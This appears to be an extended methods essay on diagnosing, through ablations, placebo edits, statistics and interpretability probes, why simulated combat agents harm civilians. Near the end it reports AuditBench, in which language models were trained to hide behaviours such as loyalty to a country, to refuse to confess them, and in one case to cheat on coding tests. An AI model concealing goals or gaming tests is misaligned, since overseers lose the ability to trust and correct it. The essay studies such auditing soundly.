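A frozen column trained only in crowded towns may stall in an empty market because it has never seen one. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by altering Atari video games, mostly in ways that made them easier. In Kangaroo they removed the deadly monkeys and coconuts, and in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped the cars. People who had practised the original games scored higher on 13 of 15 altered ones, while trained agents usually scored much lower. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from raw pixels, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

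Removing a danger from a battle could therefore make a column worse at fighting, and a drop in harm could be part of a general collapse in performance. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped with new colours but still did badly on most of the games with altered rules, so a column that reads unit positions from a map could have the same trouble. Including some empty markets in training would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different agent. To test an existing network, the experimenter needs to compare the edit with others that are equally unfamiliar to the network.

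The crowd also blocks sight and movement. With the people gone, the column may see three defenders from the market gate instead of one, and change its route or its fire for that reason alone. If moving dummies are unsuitable, the simulator can count the defenders visible from fixed points along each road and time how long a vehicle takes to pass. Before any trained agent enters the town, the experimenter can add stalls or screens until these figures match those measured with the crowd present.

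An edit may also leave the agent fewer chances to do harm. Suppose 300 civilians come within range over 100 battles and the column hits 30 of them. After an edit that shortens the battles, 120 come within range and it hits 12. Total harm falls by 60%, but the column still hits one in ten. However, if the edit removed the column's reason to seek out crowds, then meeting fewer people is the effect under study, and reporting only the hit rate hides it. One solution is to start some battles with the column already at the edge of the market and the same people in range, and compare its fire with and without the edit. Full battles then show how often it goes to the market.

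Some civilians die because the agent mistakes them for soldiers, and an ablation can add to these mistakes. If the agent has learned that people who run are civilians, invulnerable civilians who stand still will look like soldiers to it, and it may shoot more of them. The experimenter can control for this by replacing the agent's own detection with perfect information, as REBAR allows, provided this is done in both the original and the changed world. Misidentification can't explain any harm that persists under this control.

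Harm also falls when an agent gets weaker, because a column that loses its lead vehicles outside the town never reaches the market. The usual check is the win rate, but that depends on the opponent. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) trained agents for a competitive game from ten seeds, the numbers that start a program's random-number generator. After 12,000 episodes, their win rates against a player that moved at random ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, and the two weakest agents were still improving. Win rates in self-play correlated only moderately with these results (0.47). Equal training time therefore doesn't guarantee equal skill, and a column's record against its own training partner is a poor measure of skill. A better check is to send both columns against the same fixed set of garrisons in a town without civilians.

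Changing the opponent's stake can disrupt a frozen column for reasons unrelated to the diversion. Blüml and colleagues describe Pong agents that had learned to judge the ball's height from the enemy paddle's position and played worse when the enemy stood still. A column might similarly use the soldiers' departure from the bridge as its cue to advance. If they stayed, it might hesitate outside the market even if it had never attacked anyone to draw them off.

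When both sides keep learning, the opponent's strategy may never settle. For example, the garrison moves its guns to the market road, the column switches to the ring road, the garrison follows, and the column switches back. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a single agent climbing a smooth, fixed objective cannot cycle like this, but two learners can, even when each has only two actions. The recorded score can stay flat throughout, which in single-agent training signals that learning has finished. An experimenter who takes one measurement in each world could therefore be comparing opposite points of the same cycle. Averaging the attack rate over many copies saved late in training reduces this risk, and training the column against a garrison with a fixed network removes this source of cycling.

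### One set-up, several outcomes

Even when learning does settle, the same set-up can produce different outcomes depending on the agents' initial policies. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can play safe and catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started two learners from a grid of 441 pairs of initial policies. Ordinary policy-gradient learning, in which each player adjusts its policy to raise its own score, reached the cooperative outcome from 27.0% of the starting points. A method that also accounts for how the other player will learn raised this to 42.6%.

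A simulated battle might likewise have one stable outcome in which the column attacks the market and the garrison rescues the wounded, and another in which the garrison stays put and the column drives around the market. If the first appears in 27% of training runs, an experimenter who trains five columns has about a one in five chance of never seeing it. Ten runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. With few runs, an ablation can seem to stop the attacks when training happened to produce the other outcome. The experimenter should report every run's attack rate as well as the average, because an average of 27% might come from columns that attack either always or never.

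### Placebo edits and matched battles

A placebo edit matches the ablation in size and kind but should not affect the reason under test. If the ablation deletes thirty civilians, the placebo might delete thirty handcarts from the same streets. If the ablation sets the garrison's concern for civilians to zero, the placebo might set its concern for an empty warehouse to zero. The experimenter compares the ablation with both the placebo and the original battle. In HarvestBench, the placebo edit to the prompt was irrelevant text of the same length as the deleted lines.

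Edits meant to be neutral can have large effects. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the language model Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided, after reasoning in writing, whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the disturbance must have come from breaking the usual format, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence that the missing half mattered. Mendi and Bent therefore measure the content's influence by the 12.6-point gap between the two figures, which shows how many more decisions stayed the same when the model kept half of its real reasoning than when it had only filler.

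A single placebo may be milder or stranger than the ablation, so it helps to have several. Suppose an experimenter tries nineteen placebo edits and the ablation changes the attack rate more than any of them. If the ablation were another edit of the same sort, it would have only a 1-in-20 chance of producing the largest change.

Matching the battles removes another kind of noise. The experimenter runs each battle in both worlds from the same starting state and with the same seed, then looks at the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the benefit as

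$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{pair}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_{\text{ind}})-\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated effect, $n$ is the number of seeds, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the outcomes with and without the change. If seeds that give high values in one world also give high values in the other, the covariance is positive and pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the covariance is negative, pairing makes it worse.

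Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income over 22 seeds. The basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. When runs were paired by seed, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Without pairing, it ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which is consistent with the basic income having no effect. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the training settled into, and that the basic income shifted policy only slightly within that regime. Pairing would probably help less in a combat ablation that moves training from one stable outcome to another.

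*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a seed fixes a program's sequence of random numbers but not necessarily its result. If two battles start from the same seed and the column fires one extra shot in one of them, that shot might use up the random number that would have decided the next gust of wind, and from then on the two battles have little in common. Using separate random number generators for aim, weather and civilian movement keeps the rest of the battle matched.

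### Replaying a battle

If experimenters select the battles in which an agent did the most harm, as they will naturally want to, an ablation that does nothing can appear to reduce harm. Suppose a column attacks the market in 60% of battles, more or less at random. The experimenter collects the battles in which it attacked, removes the garrison's stake, and runs them again with fresh random draws. The column attacks in 60% of the reruns, which is its usual rate, but comparing that with the 100% in the selected battles makes the ablation appear to have caused the drop.

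Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, solve this problem for language-model agents that do simulated office work, such as paying customers compensation for late deliveries. When an agent has failed a task, a second model reads the record and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test then goes as follows:

1. Restore the office to its exact state before that step, by repeating every earlier action and checking that every observation comes out identical.
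2. Carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue on its own, five times.
3. Restore the same state again, carry out the agent's own original action, and let it continue five times. This is the placebo.
4. Subtract the success rate in step 3 from the success rate in step 2.

When Canale and Soulis picked random steps in runs that had failed and replayed the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo for comparison, this would have looked like a working repair method, but its effect was −0.6 points after they subtracted the placebo. Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models they tested, proposed actions that led to success 55.8% of the time, 51.3 points more than the placebo.

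In one failed run, several models proposed rewriting an email at step 43. With that change, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes with the placebo, so the attempted repair seems to have made things worse.

In a combat version, the experimenter would restore the battle to the moment before the column chooses its road, then run it many times under each of three conditions: unchanged, with a placebo edit, and with the ablation. The column would also need a way to learn about the change. The column in the example, which attacks 60% of the time, would attack in about 60% of runs under all three conditions, and the apparent fall from 100% would disappear.

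Canale and Soulis also discard runs that are too unstable. They replay each candidate five times and keep a failure only if the agent recovers by itself at most 20% of the time, and a success only if it succeeds again at least 80% of the time. This leaves 103 of 143 runs. Selecting battles in which the column nearly always attacks would make an effect easier to see, but the result would apply only to such battles.

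A successful repair does not identify the original cause of a failure. Canale and Soulis point out that when an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step can fix the outcome. Similarly, blocking the market road would stop every column from driving down it, whatever its reason for going there.

### Battles, training runs and sample sizes

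If an experimenter tests one frozen policy, each battle is a separate observation of that policy, and the conclusion applies only to that policy. If they retrain agents, each training run is one observation, however many battles the resulting agent fights.

Mendi and Bent trained their model three times with the same reward and different seeds, and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its reasoning. The results were +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. Each was statistically significant when they treated the individual decisions as observations, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported an effect in either direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had shown a similar problem by splitting ten training runs with identical settings into two groups of five and finding a "significant" difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

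More battles can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose attack rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the experimenter trains four columns in each world. Even if each column fights a million battles, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the worlds is about ±35 points.

Two calculations give a sense of the numbers an experimenter needs. Both use the usual 5% two-sided significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. For a frozen policy whose rate of harm falls from $p_1=0.4$ to $p_2=0.2$, the number of battles in each version is

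$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.40}{0.04}\approx 79$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For retrained agents, let $d$ be the difference between the two worlds in standard deviations. The number of training runs in each world is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

which gives about 16 for a difference of one standard deviation. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 17, because the experimenter also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. If runs vary by 20 points, these 16 or 17 columns per world can detect a change of 20 points in the attack rate. Detecting a change of 10 points takes about 63.

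Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If runs with the same seed have a correlation of 0.5 across the two worlds, about 8 pairs are enough, or 10 with the correction for small samples. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much the paired difference varies, and choosing in advance the smallest effect worth detecting. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, caution that the real error rates can differ from the calculated ones when the data break a test's assumptions. That is a real possibility here, because columns that attack either always or never produce data that are far from normally distributed.

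### Interactions and apparent persistence

For overdetermined harm, the experimenter has to combine two changes. In the worked game, the overdetermined agent gains 4 points from the quicker road and 7 from the diversion. With the noisy-choice formula used earlier ($\tau=1$), its attack rates in the four combinations are:

| | Garrison reacts | Garrison does not react |
|---|---|---|
| Original detour | 100% | 98% |
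| Slightly better detour | 99.8% | 27% |

Removing the garrison's stake lowers the rate by 2 points with the original detour and by 73 points with the better one. The difference between these two effects, 71 points, is the interaction.

Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. The advantage $A$ is proportional to the log-odds of attacking in this formula, and removing the stake lowers it by 7 points in both rows, so there is no interaction on that scale. There is one in the rates because a rate near 100% can barely rise further, however strong the agent's reasons are. An interaction in the log-odds would mean that the two gains depend on each other, as they would if an empty bridge were useful only to a column that arrived early.

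Interactions take many battles to detect. Suppose removing the stake lowers the attack rate from 40% to 20% with one detour and leaves it at 40% with the other. To detect this 20-point interaction with the same power, the experimenter needs about 173 battles in each of the four versions, or 692 in total, compared with 158 for the simple comparison.

Showing that an agent's behaviour has not changed also takes a lot of data. If the column attacks in 8 of 20 battles before an ablation and 6 of 20 after it, the difference is not significant, and an experimenter might report that the attacks persisted. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 19, so the attacks may have almost stopped.

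To claim persistence, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 10 points, and then show with an equivalence test that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 10 points of zero. If the true rate is 40% in both worlds, about 412 battles in each give an 80% chance of passing. Showing that an agent is indifferent therefore takes roughly five times as much data as showing that a gain from harm accounted for half of its attacks.

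### What behaviour can predict about untested worlds

However large the experiment, it covers a limited number of worlds. The theorem by Bellot and colleagues on predicting agents, which came up earlier in the case of the medical AI, specifies when behaviour in one world is enough to rule out an action in another. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and no extra information available to the agent when it decides, an observer can rule out the action $d^*$ after a change that fixes some feature at the value $z$ if and only if another action $d$ satisfies

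$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d}(z)\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z)+1-P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $P_d(z)$ is how often the feature already had that value in training when the agent took action $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst that $d$ could do after the change, and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do.

Suppose a change keeps the garrison on the bridge whatever happens. Suppose also that in training, the garrison stayed in 90% of the battles in which the column took the detour, and the column averaged 0.7 when the garrison stayed. In the battles in which the column struck, the garrison stayed 80% of the time, and the column averaged 0.3 when it did. Nobody knows how the remaining battles would have gone if the garrison had been forced to stay. But the detour would average 0.63 even if it had scored 0 in all of them,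 and the strike would average only 0.44 even if it had scored 1 in all of them, so the observer can rule out the strike.

The figures would be less helpful for a typical coercive column. Its strikes usually draw the garrison off, so the garrison might have stayed in only 10% of them. The best case for the strike is then 0.93, which the observer can't rule out. The more reliably harm has worked in training, the less an observer can learn from training behaviour about what the agent would do if harm stopped working.

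The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions match the training world, that it maximizes expected utility given those beliefs, and that the observer can see the utility it maximizes. The agent must also take the change into account, and a frozen column can't do that if it can't see the garrison's new orders. Bellot and colleagues show that the other assumptions can be loosened, but the bounds widen. In the medical example, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could range from −1 to 1, and the data guaranteed only that it was at least −0.4. If the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, this lower bound drops to −0.55. If the AI pursues a substitute for the real goal and nobody knows how the two are related, the bound drops to −1, so behaviour in training gives no information about the choice.

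This last case is a serious problem for combat agents, because the experimenter runs ablations to find out what the agent values. If a column values deaths for their own sake, its utility differs from the score in the log, and the theorem does not apply without an assumption about how the two are related.

The paper also shows that data from several worlds tighten the bounds, provided that the agent's beliefs are accurate in all of them, so each extra ablation can help to predict the next world. Knowing how the world works can also help. For example, a simulator's programmer may know that the garrison sometimes stays because of a random draw unrelated to anything else in the battle. Those battles are a fair sample of what happens when the garrison stays, so the experimenter can use their average score directly instead of assuming the best or worst about the rest.

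At the other extreme, the agent knows that some part of the world has changed, but neither it nor the observer knows how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot rule out any action, whatever the agent did in training. An example is telling a column only that its next enemy will treat casualties differently. Information about the new world, such as how often its garrisons leave their posts, can narrow the possibilities.

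### From the tested battle to other settings

Suppose that removing the garrison's stake reduces a column's attacks on the market clearly more than any placebo edit does, and the column still fights well. The table shows what this result supports as claims extend further beyond the experiment.

| Where someone applies the result | What it supports | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same network in similar battles | This column attacks the market at least partly for the diversion | A confound that the controls missed |
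| The same network on new maps or against new opponents | It may attack wherever it expects a diversion | The network misreads the scene, or harm has other uses there |
| New networks from the same training set-up | The set-up can produce coercive columns | Other runs settle into other outcomes |
| Another simulator | Coercion is worth testing for | Different rules about how people react to casualties |
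| A real military system | Coercion is a possible hazard, of unknown frequency | People, data and time pressure that the simulator left out |

Agents can carry their skills to new maps if they train on enough of them. In the four games McKee and colleagues studied, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels shrank to roughly zero once agents had trained on about 1,000 levels. In Capture the Flag, a team game and the closest of the four to combat, agents trained on a single level had an Elo rating of 258 on new levels. Training on 1,000 levels raised this to 1,349, and training on 10,000 raised it only slightly further. But these figures measure skill. A column could be just as good at capturing bridges in a new town and still treat the market differently, because deaths there benefit it more or less than they did in the training towns. The experimenter should therefore keep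 some whole towns out of training and repeat the ablations in them.

Variety among training partners helped in only some of the games, but it did help in Capture the Flag, where raising the number of agents that trained together from 1 to 16 improved the rating from 751 to 1,145. A column that has faced many garrisons in training still needs testing against ones it has never faced.

Claims about a training set-up rest on the share of training runs that produced a coercive column. If 6 runs out of 16 did, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Agents that learned together may also have developed conventions that work only between them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) checked for this in simulated traffic by testing all 25 pairings of agents from five seeds. Performance held up when agents met partners from other seeds, which the paper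 attributes to the agents all starting from a policy trained to imitate human driving. Columns and garrisons that learn from scratch lack this shared starting point, so the experimenter should test each column against garrisons from other runs. A column that attacks the market only when it faces its own training partner has probably learned a convention specific to that pair.

Moving to another simulator changes the gains. The simulator's programmers decide whether civilians set off mines or soldiers abandon their posts to help the wounded, and another team might decide differently. Repeating a diagnosis in a second combat simulator would show how much it depends on such decisions, but nobody seems to have done this. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their results come from one simulated office.

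In real systems, unlike in all of these experiments, the AI is often only one part of a larger process. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone is testing it. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests of military targeting should cover the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, chain of command and pace of work. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of test questions may behave very differently under such conditions.

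At that speed, civilians could die because an operator approved a bad recommendation without time to check it, whatever the model's reason for making it. Experimenters could test for this by varying the operators' conditions as well as the model's. In an exercise, two groups of operators would receive the same list of recommended targets, some close to civilians. One group would have 20 seconds for each target and the other ten minutes. If the hurried group approved more of the dangerous strikes, part of the harm would come from the pace of the work, which ablating only the model's simulated world would not reveal.

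## What looking inside the agent adds

Different internal processes can lead an agent to the same choices. Suppose a column drives through the market in the same way whether the simulator labels the people there as civilians or as handcarts. It may be unable to tell them apart, or it may detect the difference and ignore it. A column that attacks only where the garrison will react may predict the soldiers' retreat before it fires, or it may only have learned that attacks succeed in towns without ambulances. More behavioural tests can narrow these possibilities. An experimenter with access to the network can also look for a prediction of the retreat and check whether it affects the choice.

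A neural network passes each observation through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The last layer's activations determine the action. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the earlier layers' activations represent.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. The experimenter records the agent's activations in many battles and labels each recording with a fact, such as whether a certain square holds a civilian or a handcart. The experimenter then fits the probe, usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the label, leaving the agent's network unchanged. If the probe also predicts the label well in new battles, the activations contain information about that fact.

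If the observation already includes a code for people, a probe of the agent's activations could succeed just by finding a copy of that code. The experimenter should therefore compare this probe with one that reads only the observation and one that reads the activations of an untrained network.

The nearest evidence that trained agents represent how others behave comes from Overcooked, a cooperative soup-making game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with partners who worked at different speeds on two tasks, and let the agent choose which task its partner did. Probes could not predict the partner's speed at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the agent saw more of the partner's work. They were most accurate on agents that had trained with varied partners and could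 assign the tasks, and much less accurate on agents that had trained with equally varied partners but had no influence over them.

A coercive column influences the garrison, so its network may also learn to represent how the soldiers react. But if every garrison in training left the bridge after casualties, the network had no variation to predict and may have learned only that the market road scores well. The probe would also have no examples of garrisons that stay. So failing to decode a predicted retreat from such a column is not evidence that the column is indifferent.

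### Reading the value estimate

If the agent has a critic, the experimenter can place the column at the entrance to the market and compare the critic's estimates of future reward with and without civilians ahead. In the worked game, removing the civilians would lower an accurate critic's estimate by 7 points for the coercive agent and leave it unchanged for the indifferent one. The estimate would also fall by 7 points for the overdetermined agent, whose choice of road does not show why it harms civilians.

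The fall doesn't show where the benefit comes from. To find out, the experimenter could stage an accident that wounds civilians without making them run, so that the mines stay in place. If the critic's estimate rises before any soldier has moved, the critic has probably linked casualties with an easier bridge.

However, the policy may not choose its road for that reason, because a critic and a policy can learn different things, as they did in CoinRun. The critic may also never have been trained on an empty market, so its estimate there could be meaningless. Removing handcarts instead of people serves as a control, showing how much the estimate changes when something other than people is removed.

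### Suppressing a predicted retreat

To learn whether a prediction affects the agent's choice, the experimenter has to change the prediction inside the network and see what the agent does. Nobody seems to have done this in a combat simulator with civilians, so the following design is a proposal. It uses a column that has trained against many garrisons, some of which leave the bridge to rescue the wounded. The sign that the soldiers will stay is parked ambulances in some towns and an intercepted radio order in others.

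1. Save each battle just before the column chooses its road. From that point, send a scripted column to attack the market and record whether the soldiers leave.
2. Fit a probe to the agent's activations at the saved moment, using those records as labels. Fit it in the towns with ambulances and test it in the towns with radio orders.
3. Change the activations so that the probe's output matches its average for garrisons that stay.
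4. Let the agent choose its road and play out the battle.

The scripted attack matters because, in the agent's own battles, soldiers mostly leave when the agent attacks. A probe fitted to those battles might detect the agent's plan to attack instead of a prediction about the garrison. Testing the probe on a second sign checks whether it detects only ambulances.

If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $a$ is the desired output, the smallest change that produces it is

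$$h'=h+\frac{a-w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

In a toy network with two activations, $h=(2,1)$ and $w=(3,4)$, the probe's output is 10. Setting it to 0 changes the activations to $(0.8,-0.6)$.

Under the noisy-choice formula used earlier ($\tau=1$), suppressing the predicted retreat should lower the coercive agent's rate of striking from 98% to 5%, even though the soldiers in these battles really would leave. Inserting a predicted retreat where the garrison will stay should raise the rate from 5% to 98%. Neither edit should affect an indifferent agent. The overdetermined agent would still strike after the suppression unless the experimenter also improved the detour.

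As with an ablation, a fall in strikes is only informative if the agent can still fight. These invented figures show two edits that reduce strikes equally:

| Measure | Before the edit | Clean edit | Damaging edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the market | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Reaches the bridge in an empty town | 95% | 94% | 40% |
| Shots at soldiers that hit | 60% | 59% | 25% |

The damaging edit made the column get lost and aim badly, so we can learn little from it about the predicted retreat. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing an internal edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit to the wrong target. Here, the wrong target could be a prediction about the weather. If a random edit of the same size also stops the attacks, the probe's direction has no special role.

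The experimenter also has to follow the battle beyond the first decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered action changes the history that later decisions depend on. A column that turns away from the market might attack another crowd on the ring road. It might also recompute the prediction from its next observation and turn back, so the edit should stay in place until the column commits to a road.

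### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game. For every square, the researchers fitted probes to predict which side the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each.

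Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's future route. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read only the board. The maps grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route in both. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long path in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, and pushed the box the long way in 56.2% to 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8% to 33.7% and 4.1% to 31.5%,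 so the first set of results alone would overstate how precise the edits were.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan in a similar agent without probes. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, high numbers mark squares from which the agent will move itself or a box in a particular direction.

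Erasing the previous step's information from the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased it from 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. They could make the agent take a different move in 88.1% of cases by rewriting the channels for box and agent movements.

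The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to extend the agent's abilities. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards. When they strengthened the connections that extend a path from one square to the next by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar path channels in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

The Sokoban result is good evidence that a game-playing agent can hold a plan internally, and that an experimenter can find the plan and change it. A choice between the market and the ring road is the same kind of plan. But Sokoban has no opponent, and the agent sees the whole board. Predicting what a garrison will do is a different task. The Overcooked study found information in the agent about what another player would do, but didn't test whether the agent used it.

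### Information the agent does not use

A probe can succeed even when the information it finds has little effect on behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a probe for the agent's own direction of movement scored 72.3 out of 100 at prediction, but using it to edit the activations produced the intended action only 7.1% of the time. The probe for box movements scored 86.4, and its edits worked 49.3% of the time. According to the path-channel study, one reason for the gap is that the agent's planned path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

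*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a starker example from a language model trained on board games. Activations in the middle of the network showed whether it was X's or O's turn. Pushing the activations from one player's turn towards the other's never switched the output between X's moves and O's, at any strength or layer the researchers tried. Very large random pushes did disrupt the output, so the edits were reaching the computation. The model presumably used something else to determine whose move to output.

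A model can also encode information about its opponent's behaviour without making full use of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) had three open language models play simple games against opponents with fixed but hidden strategies. Probes on the models' activations usually estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models did when asked. Yet shifting the activations towards a different opponent strategy brought the models' play closer to how they would play against that opponent in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In about 95% of games, a player who acted on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did.

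In a simulated war, this means a model could internally represent how Eastland's government will react to civilian deaths, give a less accurate prediction when asked, and choose a target without making much use of either the representation or the prediction.

Another possibility is that later layers override what earlier ones compute. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without the search it normally uses to check its moves. The researchers read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not.

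The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. Probes could decode later moves of the winning line, and disrupting that information made the winning move less likely. But the winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer play. The network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move in 97.0% of the puzzles. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to an opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

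A combat network could do something similar. It might predict that the soldiers will leave the bridge, estimate a higher score for the market road, and still take the ring road because it tends to take sheltered streets. Someone who had only the probe and the value estimate would call the network coercive. A habit of taking the market road could also override a correct prediction that the soldiers will stay.

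### Side effects and misleading pictures

The chess experiment also shows that an edit can cause errors elsewhere. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safety is useful in many positions, and the edit weakened it in all of them. One set of activations often contributes to several abilities, so suppressing a predicted retreat could also make a column misjudge where soldiers are. Stronger edits are riskier, and in the 2024 Sokoban study they caused random actions.

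Saliency maps need no edits to the network, but they are weaker evidence. They colour each part of an image according to how much it affects the network's output, which is often measured by blurring one part at a time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested a popular interpretation of these maps in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The maps highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the gap or reflected the whole scene, the highlighting did not change to match.

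In a survey of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps, only three came with further experimental evidence. A bright patch over the market on such a map could mean that the column is aiming at civilians, avoiding them, or looking at a corner where defenders often appear. Blurring the crowd also creates an image that the simulator could never produce, so the network's response to it may be odd. Removing the crowd in the simulator avoids that problem.

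Attention maps show how strongly one part of the input contributes to the processing of another, but a map alone is also not evidence that the network uses that link. Sandmann and colleagues cut a single attention link in the chess network, from the square of a planned later move to the square of the first move. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this changed the winning move's odds more than cutting all 4,095 other links in that part of the network, which is evidence that the network uses the link.

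### What activation-reading tools add for language models

Researchers have tested directly whether reading a language model's activations helps to predict the result of an ablation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, a system in which one model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses. The first model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour appears after each edit.

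Next, a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads one of the original transcripts and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose
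- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features with short labels

No tool improved the predictions overall for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predictor. The tools sometimes helped, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

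In a simulated war, an interpretability tool might show that the model is representing crowds, concessions and a railway station, but all three are already in the briefing. The experimenter still has to edit the sentence about concessions to learn whether it affects the agent's behavior.

*AuditBench* had reached a partly similar conclusion in February 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

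Tools that read or alter activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the investigator didn't use it. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming-contest problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on its tests.

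Natural-language autoencoders have a better record at suggesting what to investigate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

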